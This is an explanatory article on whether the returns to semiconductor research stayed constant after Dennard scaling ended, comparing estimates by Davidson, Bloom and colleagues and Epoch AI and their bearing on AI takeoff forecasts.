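# Have the returns to semiconductor research stayed constant since Dennard scaling ended?

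## Research returns and the end of Dennard scaling

The returns to semiconductor research are the gains in chip performance that come with a given increase in research effort. Economists and AI forecasters often express them as a single number, the returns parameter r, which is the number of times performance per dollar doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative research input is all the research effort that has gone into chips up to a given date, measured in inflation-adjusted dollars or researcher-years. AI forecasters usually measure performance per dollar in FLOP per dollar, the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar of hardware buys.

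Chip performance has grown exponentially for more than half a century, but the source of the growth has changed. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Until about 2005, Dennard scaling also held, so smaller transistors ran faster while the power drawn by each unit of chip area stayed constant. When Dennard scaling ended, chipmakers turned to putting several processors on one chip, to designs specialised for narrow kinds of work, and later to a new way of printing fine patterns. Analysts disagree about how this affected the returns to research, r. Some find that r was close to five both before and after the change, some conclude that it fell, and others conclude that the source of progress shifted from transistors to chip design.

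The disagreement affects forecasts of AI takeoff. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) treats takeoff speed as how quickly AI capabilities will improve as AI systems collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. Davidson's model calculates how many such systems the available hardware could run in each year, so it requires an assumption about how the price of computation changes over time. In his illustration, a rented AI chip costs about a dollar an hour and performs 10^14 operations a second. A standard median estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so renting the equivalent computing power would cost about ten dollars an hour. Each doubling of FLOP per dollar halves that price. If AI systems also did chip research, better chips would mean more researchers, and r would determine what happened next.

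### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates of r start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit the equation to data, write it as follows:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of the technology, measured here in FLOP per dollar, and the left side is its proportional growth rate. I is the research input at a given moment, such as the number of researchers. The constant θ fixes the units. The two exponents determine the returns to research.

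Lambda (λ) measures how much the pace of progress rises when more research is done at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Below 1, some parallel work is wasted because teams duplicate one another or wait on the same result. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41%. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly high waste from parallel work across earlier estimates, though these were not specific to chips.

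Beta (β) measures how fast progress gets harder as the technology improves. If β is zero, a given team produces the same percentage improvement every year, but if β is positive, that percentage shrinks as the technology improves. Chips are the standard example of a positive β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

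The returns parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, and it has a simple interpretation on a steady path, where research input grows at a constant rate g_I and technology at a constant rate g_A. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. That requires I^λ to grow exactly as fast as A^β:

λ · g_I = β · g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

Suppose r is 5 and research input grows 6% a year, with continuous compounding. FLOP per dollar then grows 30% a year. In the roughly 11.5 years that research input takes to double, FLOP per dollar doubles five times, a 32-fold improvement. From steady growth, we can estimate only the ratio λ/β. An r of 5 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.2, or from λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and the growth rates would be the same.

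Forecasters mostly apply r to cumulative input, which takes one more step. Rearranging the equation and integrating over time gives

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β · θ · ∫ I^λ dt

Once the technology has improved so much that its starting level hardly matters, A^β is proportional to the integral on the right. With λ = 1, that integral is cumulative research input. A is then proportional to cumulative input raised to the power 1/β, which equals r, so each doubling of cumulative input brings r doublings of output. The same is true with λ below 1 if input grows at a steady exponential rate, because the yearly flow and the accumulated total then rise in proportion. On other paths, a doubling of the total can bring more than r doublings of output if it is spread over many years, because less work is wasted, or fewer if it is concentrated in a short burst.

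A high r is consistent with the finding that chip research has become much harder, because r measures doublings of performance per doubling of research, and chip performance has doubled many times. With λ = 1 and r = 5, each doubling of performance raises the research needed for the next one by about 15%. Over twenty doublings, or forty years at the pace of Moore's law, the research needed per doubling rises 16-fold, which is close to the increase that Bloom and colleagues report.

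Estimating r by dividing one growth rate by another is a shortcut that is only as reliable as its steady-path assumption. Erdil and colleagues tested it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed development records. The program's efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran, a stand-in for research input, grew 23%, giving a ratio of 2.4. A full statistical fit to the same data gave an r of about 0.8, roughly a third as large. Davidson's report uses the shortcut, according to Erdil and colleagues, and Bloom and colleagues use something close to it. The error is probably smaller for chips, because chip research has grown more smoothly than a volunteer chess project, but the Stockfish result is a reason not to treat the ratio as a direct measurement.

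### When research feeds on its own results

Once AI systems do all the chip research, doubling the performance of the chips they run on (A) also doubles the research input (I) that a fixed budget buys. Progress then speeds up if r, the number of doublings of A that each doubling of I produces, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

Substituting A for I in the Jones equation makes the condition exact. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A when λ exceeds β, that is, when r exceeds the self-acceleration threshold of 1. If λ = 1, β = 0.2 and the growth rate starts at 30% a year, it reaches 52% after chip performance doubles once. If β is 2 instead, which makes r equal to 0.5, the growth rate falls to 15% after one doubling. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which addresses the same question for AI software, calls the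 slowing case a "fizzle".

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the individual values of λ and β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, r is still 5, yet one doubling raises the growth rate from 30% to only about 40%. The threshold for r is 1 only in the simplest model. In a variant that Erdil and colleagues work through, an economy reinvests its output in the capital that does its research. Growth then accelerates when r + α exceeds 1, where α is the exponent on capital in the production function, so a lower r is enough. In both versions, accelerating growth makes A infinite at a finite date, which is a sign that the model is being applied beyond the range where it is credible.

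An r of 5 is so far above the threshold that returns could have halved after 2005 without dropping below it, though a fall that large would still change the pace of any acceleration a good deal. Whether returns fell depends partly on what happened to the transistor.

### How Dennard scaling worked

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a channel between two others, the source and the drain. Little current flows until the gate voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel.

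Engineers in the early 1970s knew that shortening a transistor's channel without other changes made it a worse switch, because the drain began to interfere with the gate's control over the current. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) described a way to avoid this. They divided the voltages and every dimension, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor k. They also multiplied by k the concentration of the impurities that set the silicon's electrical properties. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same at every corresponding point, so the electrons move as they did before. The team built transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick, a k of 5, and found that their current-voltage curves nearly coincided once the voltage and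 current scales for the smaller device were divided by five.

Current and capacitance (the charge stored per volt) both fall by a factor of k. Capacitance falls because the area of each component shrinks by k² while the layers move closer together by k. Switching time is voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it also falls by a factor of k. The power each transistor draws is voltage times current, which falls by a factor of k². Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space, and their total power does not change.

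| Quantity | Change when dimensions and voltage shrink by k | At k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/k³ | 0.36 |

The right-hand column corresponds to one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical k per generation. The council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) calculates power per unit area as the density of logic gates, times the capacitance of each, times the clock rate, times the square of the supply voltage. Under Dennard's scaling rules, these change by k², 1/k, k and 1/k². Their product is 1, so power per unit area stays constant.

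Buyers gained more than any single row of the table shows. A chip of the same size, at roughly the same cost and power, held k² times as many transistors, and each switched k times as fast. Its raw computing capacity therefore rose by a factor of k³, or about 2.7 per generation, even without improvements in chip design.

Moore's law and Dennard scaling are easy to confuse because they held together for decades. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, while Dennard scaling describes how shrinking them affects speed and heat. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law depended on Dennard scaling, since a chip that kept gaining transistors without it would eventually melt. That is true of chips that run every transistor at full speed. Transistor counts have kept rising since Dennard scaling ended because designers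 can run the additional transistors more slowly or leave some idle.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard and colleagues noted a weak point in their 1974 paper, which was that the way current falls off below a transistor's threshold voltage does not scale. They thought this mattered mostly for memory chips, but thirty years later it mattered for all kinds of chips.

The cause is heat, which spreads out the energies of the electrons in a transistor so that a few always have enough to cross the barrier when the transistor is switched off. The spread depends on the transistor's temperature, not on its size. Engineers express it as the thermal voltage, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. According to the National Research Council, the current leaking through a switched-off transistor rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage.

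Early threshold voltages of around 800 millivolts were high enough that designers could ignore leakage. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Four generations of faithful Dennard scaling would lower an 800-millivolt threshold to about 210 millivolts and multiply leakage by nearly a million. According to the National Research Council, leakage had begun to affect the power of the whole chip by the 90-nanometre generation, and reductions in threshold voltage slowed dramatically.

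A fixed threshold voltage also limits how far the supply voltage can fall. The current that drives a switching transistor depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold, so lowering the supply alone slows the circuit. According to slides on the National Research Council (2011) study, the lowest usable threshold is 200 to 300 millivolts and the supply is three or more times that, or between 0.6 and 0.9 volts. High-performance chips of the 90-nanometre generation already ran on 1 to 1.2 volts, which left little room to lower the supply further.

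Designers chose where to stop lowering voltages by weighing speed against power. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM, treats the choice of supply and threshold voltages as an optimisation problem. A lower threshold makes the chip faster but increases leakage, and at the best compromise leakage uses about 30% as much power as useful switching. Lowering the threshold beyond that point adds more power than it saves. Cooling the chip would make its transistors switch off more sharply and allow somewhat lower voltages, but outside large computing centres the drawbacks of refrigeration usually outweigh the gains. The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it, a separate leak that needed new materials.

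The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so when voltage stops falling and only capacitance shrinks, energy drops by a factor of k per generation instead of k³. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) calculated in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that if voltage stays constant and speed still rises by k, power per unit area grows by k², doubling every generation. Designers who cannot remove the extra heat have to either reduce speed or keep fewer transistors active. The National Research Council calculated that a chip held to constant power would then gain a factor of only about 1.4 per generation, compared with the factor of three the industry had come to expect.

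That is a fall of two thirds in the number of doublings that shrinking alone delivers, and r is counted in doublings. If research effort per generation had stayed the same and engineers had found no replacement for voltage scaling, r would also have fallen by two thirds. But constant voltage is the pessimistic case. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that a modest cut in voltage would allow four times as many processors between the 65- and 32-nanometre generations, each 32% faster, with no increase in total power. That is a 5.3-fold gain over two generations, compared with about 8-fold under the ideal rule and about 2-fold at a fixed voltage. The projection assumed that manufacturers would solve several hard problems, above all the random variation in threshold voltage from one transistor to the next.

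The industry had not followed the rule exactly before then either. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work in existing systems. According to Horowitz and colleagues, voltage then fell roughly in line with feature size until the 130-nanometre generation. IBM (2005), a tutorial at a chip-design conference, showed a slower decline, with voltage falling to 0.85 of its previous value each generation instead of the 0.7 that the rule requires. Dennard, Cai and Kumar likewise found that over many generations voltage had followed the square root of channel length, which implies a factor of about 0.84. On the IBM figures, energy per device fell by 50% a generation instead of the 65% implied by the rule. The end of Dennard scaling was therefore a further departure from a rule that the industry had only ever approximated, so any break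 in the data around 2005 should be gradual.

### Why clock speeds levelled off

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. Under Dennard's rule, the clock could run 1.4 times as fast each generation at constant power density. Horowitz and colleagues report that chipmakers exceeded this, roughly doubling clock frequency each generation. The additional speed came from better circuits and from deeper pipelining, which divides each instruction into shorter steps so that a processor can handle many instructions at once. At the end of the 1980s, one clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays. The National Research Council found that this had fallen to between 12 and 25 by 2003 and 2004.

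This made chips faster and hotter. Power density rose about 30-fold over the two decades to 2005. The Council compared two Intel processors, the i486 of 1989 and the Pentium 4 of 2000, after removing the effect of better manufacturing. The Pentium 4 design was about 6 times as fast and drew 23 times the power, so each instruction used roughly four times the energy. Air cooling fails at around 130 watts per chip, and by the early 2000s the fastest processors were close to that limit.

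Chipmakers therefore reached two limits within a few years of each other. Voltage no longer fell enough to offset the extra power a faster clock used, and designers had already made the clock cycle so short that shortening it further added heat but little performance. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* quotes Roddy Urquhart of the processor firm Codasip, who recalls that Intel planned a 5 or 7 gigahertz Pentium and cancelled it because of the heat. Semiconductor Engineering dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005, and the National Research Council's slides put the stall in performance growth at 2004. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, and in 2011 the Council saw no prospect of a return to that rate.

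A change in chip design complicates comparisons of research returns before and after Dennard scaling ended. Shortening the clock cycle from about 75 gate delays to about 18 increased clock speed by a factor of four. This gain did not come from smaller transistors, and designers could achieve it only once. A measure of progress based largely on clock speed will include it in the returns to research from the 1980s and 1990s, making the following years look worse by comparison. FLOP per dollar is less affected because it also counts arithmetic that many slower units do in parallel.

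### What came after

The main sources of progress since then fall into a rough sequence.

- Until about 2004, the single-core era. A chip's performance came mostly from one processor, which each generation of smaller transistors made faster. Existing programs sped up without any change.
- From about 2005, multicore processors. Manufacturers put two, then four, then dozens of simpler processing units on a chip. Each used less energy per instruction, but programmers had to divide their work among them, and some work does not divide.
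- From the late 2000s, graphics processing units (GPUs) and then AI accelerators. GPUs carry out many similar calculations at once, a pattern that suits neural networks as well as images, and AI researchers adopted them widely after 2012. Google began running its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit, in its data centres in 2015. Such chips save energy by specialisation, meaning that their designers build them for a narrow class of work such as matrix arithmetic.
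- From about 2019, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in volume production. It prints chip patterns with light of 13.5 nanometres, a far shorter wavelength than the 193 nanometres of earlier machines, and it followed decades of research spending.

Each source added to the ones before it. A current AI accelerator contains thousands of parallel arithmetic units, specialised for matrices, on silicon patterned partly with EUV light. Its FLOP per dollar reflects research on parallelism, specialisation and lithography.

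## The case for one constant near five

Forecasters who use a single value of r for chips usually set it at about 5. Davidson estimated 5.2 from the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors, and Bloom and colleagues' study of Moore's law implies about 5. The two estimates are close, but they share some of their data.

### Davidson's estimates by era

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson divided the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research input for four periods. The table gives his figures, and the last two columns express the growth rates as doublings over each whole period.

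| Period | Cumulative input, growth per year | FLOP per dollar, growth per year | r | Doublings of input | Doublings of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 | 5.5 | 37 |
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 | 4.7 | 33 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs) | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

The input figures come from data that Bloom and colleagues assembled. Davidson took one of their series for semiconductor research spending, which includes spending by makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and adjusted it for inflation. He extended the series beyond 2015 by assuming that spending kept growing at its recent rate, so the last three years of the 2008–2018 row and the last seven of the GPU row use extrapolated spending.

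For the output figures in the first three rows, Davidson read FLOP per dollar for 1970, 2008 and 2018 off an appendix to Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. For the GPU row, he used Epoch AI's data on the prices and performance of graphics processors.

The 1970–2018 row is an average of the two rows below it, weighted by their length, so the three values give only two independent growth rates. The GPU row's sixteen years include all of 2008–2018, the period covered by the row above it, and input grew at 5.4% a year in both. The difference between an r of 4.3 and an r of 5.2 therefore comes entirely from output, for which Davidson used different chips and a longer period.

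The estimate for 2008–2018 rests on less evidence than the one for 1970–2008, because cumulative input doubled almost five times in the earlier period and less than once in the later one. The r of 4.3 for 2008–2018 is therefore sensitive to errors in the 2008 figure for FLOP per dollar. If the true figure was half what Davidson read off, r would be 5.5, and if it was double, r would be 3.0. The same errors would move the 1970–2008 estimate only to 7.0 or 7.4.

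An error of that size is quite possible, because chips on sale at the same time differ widely in value for money. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, a dataset of AI chip sales since 2023, includes three Nvidia products or product lines sold in the last quarter of 2025. The newest, the GB300, delivered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the oldest, the H100. A researcher who picked one of them to represent 2025 could be off by a factor of two because of that choice alone.

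Davidson chose the GPU figure, 5.2, as his median estimate of the current value of r. His brief explanation is that returns were very good until 2008 and have been less good since, though they look a little better for GPUs. The GPU figure is also preferable because most AI systems run on GPUs and the GPU data were the most recent he had. He adds that r could be higher if returns go back towards their long-run level, or lower if they are now worse than in 2008–2018. He describes the numbers in that part of his report, which also cover future investment, as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

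He did not expect 5.2 to hold indefinitely either. In his takeoff model, r falls towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits. He claims that one number describes the returns to chip research now and for some time ahead.

### The estimate from Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues asked a different question, whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. Many economic models assume it can. Moore's law was a good test because transistor counts had grown steadily, at about 35% a year.

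"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers from around the world, then dividing the total by the average wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. The growth rate of transistor counts did not rise, so each researcher's contribution to it fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

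Bloom and colleagues set λ equal to 1, partly because measuring research effort by spending already gives less weight to less productive researchers, whose wages are lower. β is then the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of transistor counts. They round this ratio to 7/35, so β is 0.2 and r is 5.

A β of 0.2 is very low compared with other fields. In the 2017 working-paper version of the study, β is 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, which implies an r of about 0.3, and between 2.5 and 7.2 for most measures of crop yields, which implies an r of 0.4 or less. The only lower β in the study comes from one version of the cotton data, in which research productivity rose. Chip research productivity fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the expansion worthwhile.

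The estimate is sensitive to the early spending data. If the 1971 figure captured only half of the true research effort, effort would have grown nine-fold instead of 18-fold, and r would be nearly 7. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid such an undercount by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of their 1971 total. Their other measures of the industry's research grow 8-fold to 26-fold.

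The estimates of r from transistor counts (5) and GPU prices (5.2) are not fully independent, and they agree partly by coincidence. Both use spending data from the same study, although Davidson chose a narrower series, adjusted it for general inflation instead of wages, and accumulated it over time. Transistor counts grew 35% a year and GPU performance per dollar grew 28%, but the transistor estimate also divides by faster growth in research input, so the two ratios happen to be close.

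The Moore's law estimate also cannot show that r stayed the same after 2005, because Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth of 35% a year for the whole period. They mention claims that Moore's law was slowing, but remark that there always seem to be such claims. The assumption was cautious for their purpose, since any slowdown would mean that research productivity had fallen even further, but it is not cautious for testing whether r was constant. Combined with Davidson's input figures, steady growth of 35% would imply that r rose from 4.1 before 2008 to 6.5 afterwards.

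### Why one number might last through changes of technology

The case for a single constant rests more on how little r changed as chipmakers moved from single processors to multicore chips and GPUs than on any one estimate. In Davidson's table, the highest and lowest values of r differ by a factor of 1.7, while the growth rates of FLOP per dollar differ by a factor of 2.7, so relating progress to research removes much of the variation.

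If voltage had stayed fixed after Dennard scaling ended and nothing had replaced the lost gains, r would have fallen by two thirds, from 7.1 to about 2.4. Davidson's later values are 4.3 and 5.2, so by this rough estimate other improvements made up between 40% and 60% of the loss. This somewhat overstates their contribution, because voltages did not completely stop falling.

A plausible mechanism is that chipmakers move money and engineers to another line of research when one starts to yield less, so returns across the whole industry fall more slowly than returns within any one line. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the history of computing as a succession of technologies, each following an S-curve in which progress is slow, then fast, then slow again. The long-run trend spans many of these curves, while a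 trend fitted to a short recent period captures only one, such as that of GPUs. On this view, r could have been low in 2008–2018 because one technology was in its late stage and the next was in its early stage.

The post takes the idea further than the data allow. Its fitted curve, which starts in 1900, has a rising growth rate and implies that performance per dollar now doubles in less than a year. But Epoch AI's sales data give a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023. The post also covers only output, not research spending, so a steady trend in performance per dollar could mean either constant returns or falling returns offset by faster growth in research.

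Other long-run series support part of the argument. According to AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing*, computing power per dollar rose tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century. That is 58% a year, close to the 61% that Davidson read off for 1970–2008. AI Impacts found a slower rate in more recent data, but no particular sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017. This fits a step down to a new steady rate better than a continuing decline.

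AI Impacts also describes a slower long-run estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), who found that the instructions per second a dollar buys rose tenfold every 5.6 years, or 41% a year. If that rate applied to 1970–2008, r for the period would be 4.8 instead of 7.1, leaving almost no fall to explain. But instructions are not the same as arithmetic operations, and the two series do not cover the same years. This reading of the record is the most favourable to a constant near five, and it depends on choosing the slower of two published trends.

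### Values far above the threshold

A forecaster who only wants to know whether automated chip research would speed up does not need an exact r, because every value in Davidson's table is more than four times the self-acceleration threshold of 1. Even the r of 3.0 that results from doubling the 2008 value is well above the threshold. A modest error could reverse the answer for software research, where Davidson assumes an r of only about 1.25, but an error of the same proportion would not change the answer for chips.

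Recent work on AI feedback loops is compatible with this, though it can seem to contradict it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state that semiconductors, like agriculture, fall well short of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and they cite Bloom and colleagues as evidence. They are asking how much faster new improvements arrive when the technology is 1% better and the number of human researchers is fixed. In the Jones equation the answer is 1 − β per cent, or 0.8% for chips. Since this is below 1%, growth slows unless the number of researchers rises.

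Full automation adds λ to this figure, making it 1 − β + λ, or 1.8 when λ is 1. With the same β of 0.2, progress would therefore slow with a fixed human workforce but accelerate with a fully automated one.

### The slowdown in research spending

Progress in FLOP per dollar slowed after 2008, but so did the growth of cumulative input. r can stay constant while progress slows, as long as progress keeps pace with cumulative input.

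According to Davidson, annual spending on chip research once grew by about 10% a year and more recently by about 4%. The growth rate of accumulated spending in any year is that year's spending divided by all earlier spending, so when annual spending grows more slowly, that rate takes many years to fall towards the new one. In Davidson's table, it falls from 8.5% to 5.4%.

With r fixed at 7.1, that change alone would reduce the growth of FLOP per dollar from about 61% a year to 38%. Bloom and colleagues draw the same implication from their model, in which research has to keep expanding just to hold growth constant. Growth in FLOP per dollar fell further, to 23%, so a constant r explains only part of the slowdown, as Davidson acknowledges. He regards this partial success as a reason to prefer the model to extending the past trend in FLOP per dollar, which would have predicted no slowdown.

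The growth rate of cumulative input was still gradually falling, so Davidson expected from the model that progress in FLOP per dollar would keep slowing during the 2020s unless investment in chip research rose sharply. He noted that this prediction could reverse if the only relevant research is the design of AI chips, because spending on that had probably been growing faster and might continue to do so.

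### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent models have reused older estimates of r instead of fitting new ones. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, adopts Davidson's 5.2 and gives its range as 4.3 to 7.1, the lowest and highest values in his table. Cunningham and colleagues rely on Bloom and colleagues for semiconductors. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Davidson's forecasts with five years of new data and found that Davidson had underestimated the growth of effective compute. Effective compute combines spending, chips and algorithms, so the comparison tests the overall forecast but does not determine r.

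Newer output data allow a rough check. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar of AI chips rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%. A growth rate of 49% a year is 40% with continuous compounding, well above the 28% in Davidson's GPU row.

If cumulative research input had kept growing at 5.4% a year, r for 2023–2025 would be about 7.4 (5.7 to 9.4, counting only the uncertainty in output). Input may well have grown faster during the AI boom, which would lower r. For r to be 5.2, cumulative input would have had to grow 7.7% a year. At either growth rate, there is no sign that returns have kept falling since Davidson made his estimate.

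Three years of data is too little to be more than weak evidence for any exact value. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Dividing those rates by the same 5.4% gives an r of about 1 for the first half of the period and about 13 for the second. Research on the Blackwell chips came before they went on sale, so neither number measures the returns to research done in those months.

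A longer comparison avoids some of this problem. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. That gain is also 40% a year over the roughly nine years between them. But Epoch AI takes peak performance from specification sheets and multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles, so its figures are not directly comparable with the older series for FLOP per dollar.

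### A ratio that moves from seven to four

The obvious objection to a constant r is that r fell by 40%, from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 afterwards.

A defender of the constant can reply that the estimates are too imprecise to show that r fell. Replacing Cotra's values with GPU data from a heavily overlapping period raises the later r from 4.3 to 5.2, which removes a third of the gap between the earlier and later estimates. Halving the 2008 value removes nearly half of the gap. The defender can add that difficulty changed less than the fall in r suggests. Each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 10% more research than the one before at an r of 7.1, and about 17% more at 4.3. At either value, progress gets harder far more slowly than in the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

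These replies are persuasive for the period since 2006, but small differences in r compound over long periods. Between 1970 and 2008, cumulative input doubled 4.7 times. With an r of 5.2, FLOP per dollar would have doubled about 24 times, compared with the 33 implied by Davidson's data. The difference of about nine doublings is a factor of about 600. Misreading a single value could not plausibly produce an error that large, so if the output series is even roughly right, the gap must come from the returns or from the measure of research.

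Returns to research also need not stay constant within a field. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for two measures of cancer treatment rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. They concluded that new ideas may become easier to find for a while and then harder. Chip research could have had a similar favourable period while Dennard scaling lasted.

For 2008–2018 the error from using 5.2 is much smaller. Using it gives predicted growth in FLOP per dollar of 28% a year, compared with 23% in Davidson's table, so the prediction for 2018 is too high by a factor of about 1.7. Chips on sale in a single year differ in FLOP per dollar by at least that much. A forecaster can reasonably use 5.2 for the period since the mid-2000s, but it does not fit Davidson's figures for earlier decades.

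## The case that returns fell after 2005

The end of Dennard scaling around 2005 may explain why Davidson's values for r are lower after 2008 than before. Until then, research that made transistors smaller improved chips in several ways at once. Afterward, smaller transistors brought fewer benefits, and engineers had to do further research to turn them into faster computers. Each unit of research may therefore have produced less improvement.

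### What a shrink delivered before and after

Before 2005, a new process node brought about twice as many transistors in the same area, a clock about 40% faster and roughly half the power per transistor. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, calculates the effect on a single processor. The faster clock multiplied performance by 1.4. The extra transistors multiplied it by another 1.41, under Pollack's rule that a processor's performance rises with the square root of its number of transistors. Together they doubled performance, which is less than the nearly threefold gain in raw computing capacity from ideal scaling, because one program cannot use all the added transistors at once.

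Without the faster clock, only the factor of 1.41 remains, which is half a doubling. If each node had still taken the same amount of research, r for single processors would have halved.

Even the remaining gain became harder to obtain because the added transistors produced heat. Hardavellas (2012) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* that transistor counts rose tenfold in a decade while supply voltage fell by only 30%. Dennard's rule would have cut the voltage by 68% on a chip of fixed size. With the smaller voltage cut, raising the clock speed as fast as the rule allowed would have increased power almost fivefold.

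Chipmakers therefore had to find other uses for the transistors, which took more research. Designers had to divide work among several processors, and programmers had to rewrite software that would once have sped up on its own. Roddy Urquhart of Codasip told Semiconductor Engineering that further gains will require more specialisation, and so a much wider community to design and customise processors. Davidson's input series leaves out the companies that rewrote their software. Counting that work would probably make the returns after 2005 look even lower.

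The value of the lost gains is hard to estimate, but Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues (2023) offer a rough guide in *Semiconductors after Moore's Law*. They estimated how much buyers value different features of a chip and scaled the results up to the American economy. A hundredfold improvement in speed alone would be worth more than $1 trillion, in energy efficiency about $400 billion, and in transistor density about $100 billion. Improving all three together would be worth around $10 trillion, far more than the three separate values combined, because each improvement makes the others more useful. Dennard scaling had improved all three at once. After it ended, shrinking transistors mainly increased density, the least valuable of the three on its own.

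### Single-processor performance by period

The best-known record of the slowdown is in the textbook *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025). Its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), charts processor speed since 1978 on the SPEC integer benchmarks, a standard set of ordinary programs. The table's second column gives the textbook's growth rates, compounded annually, and the next two columns convert them.

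| Period | Growth per year | Continuous rate | Years to double | Textbook's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 22% | 3.1 | Better manufacturing technology |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 42% | 1.7 | Better processor designs and the switch to microprocessors |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 21% | 3.3 | End of Dennard scaling, and few instructions left to overlap within a program |
| 2011–2015 | Under 12% | Under 11% | Over 6 | Partly the limits of parallel work |
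| 2015 to about 2022 | 9% | 9% | 8.0 | Slowing of Moore's law |

At these rates, a processor from 2022 was about 15 times as fast as one from 2003. If growth had continued at 52% a year, it would have been almost 3,000 times as fast.

One-off design gains before 2003, such as the shorter clock cycle, explain only part of the slowdown. Hennessy and colleagues estimate that manufacturing technology alone, including better circuits, would have raised performance by 35% a year between 1986 and 2003. After 2003, technology and design together raised it by only 23% a year.

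Dividing the continuous growth rate of single-processor performance by the growth rate of cumulative input gives a rough value of r. Cumulative input grew 8.5% a year before 2008 and 5.4% afterwards, according to Davidson, so r was 4.9 for 1986–2003 and has been 1.6 since 2015, a fall of two thirds. The periods do not line up exactly, and the benchmark ignores price, but small mismatches could not produce a fall that large.

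The physicist Richard Jones makes a similar argument in Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*. He objects that Bloom and colleagues measured progress by transistor counts, when users care about computing power. He instead divided research spending by the growth of processor performance, using the same spending data and an earlier edition of the textbook. The research needed to double performance rose about 18% a year, so it doubled roughly every four years, compared with about every ten on Bloom and colleagues' measure. Jones calls his method "a bit crude", because he used yearly figures without smoothing them, but he found a similar trend for Intel alone and for the whole industry.

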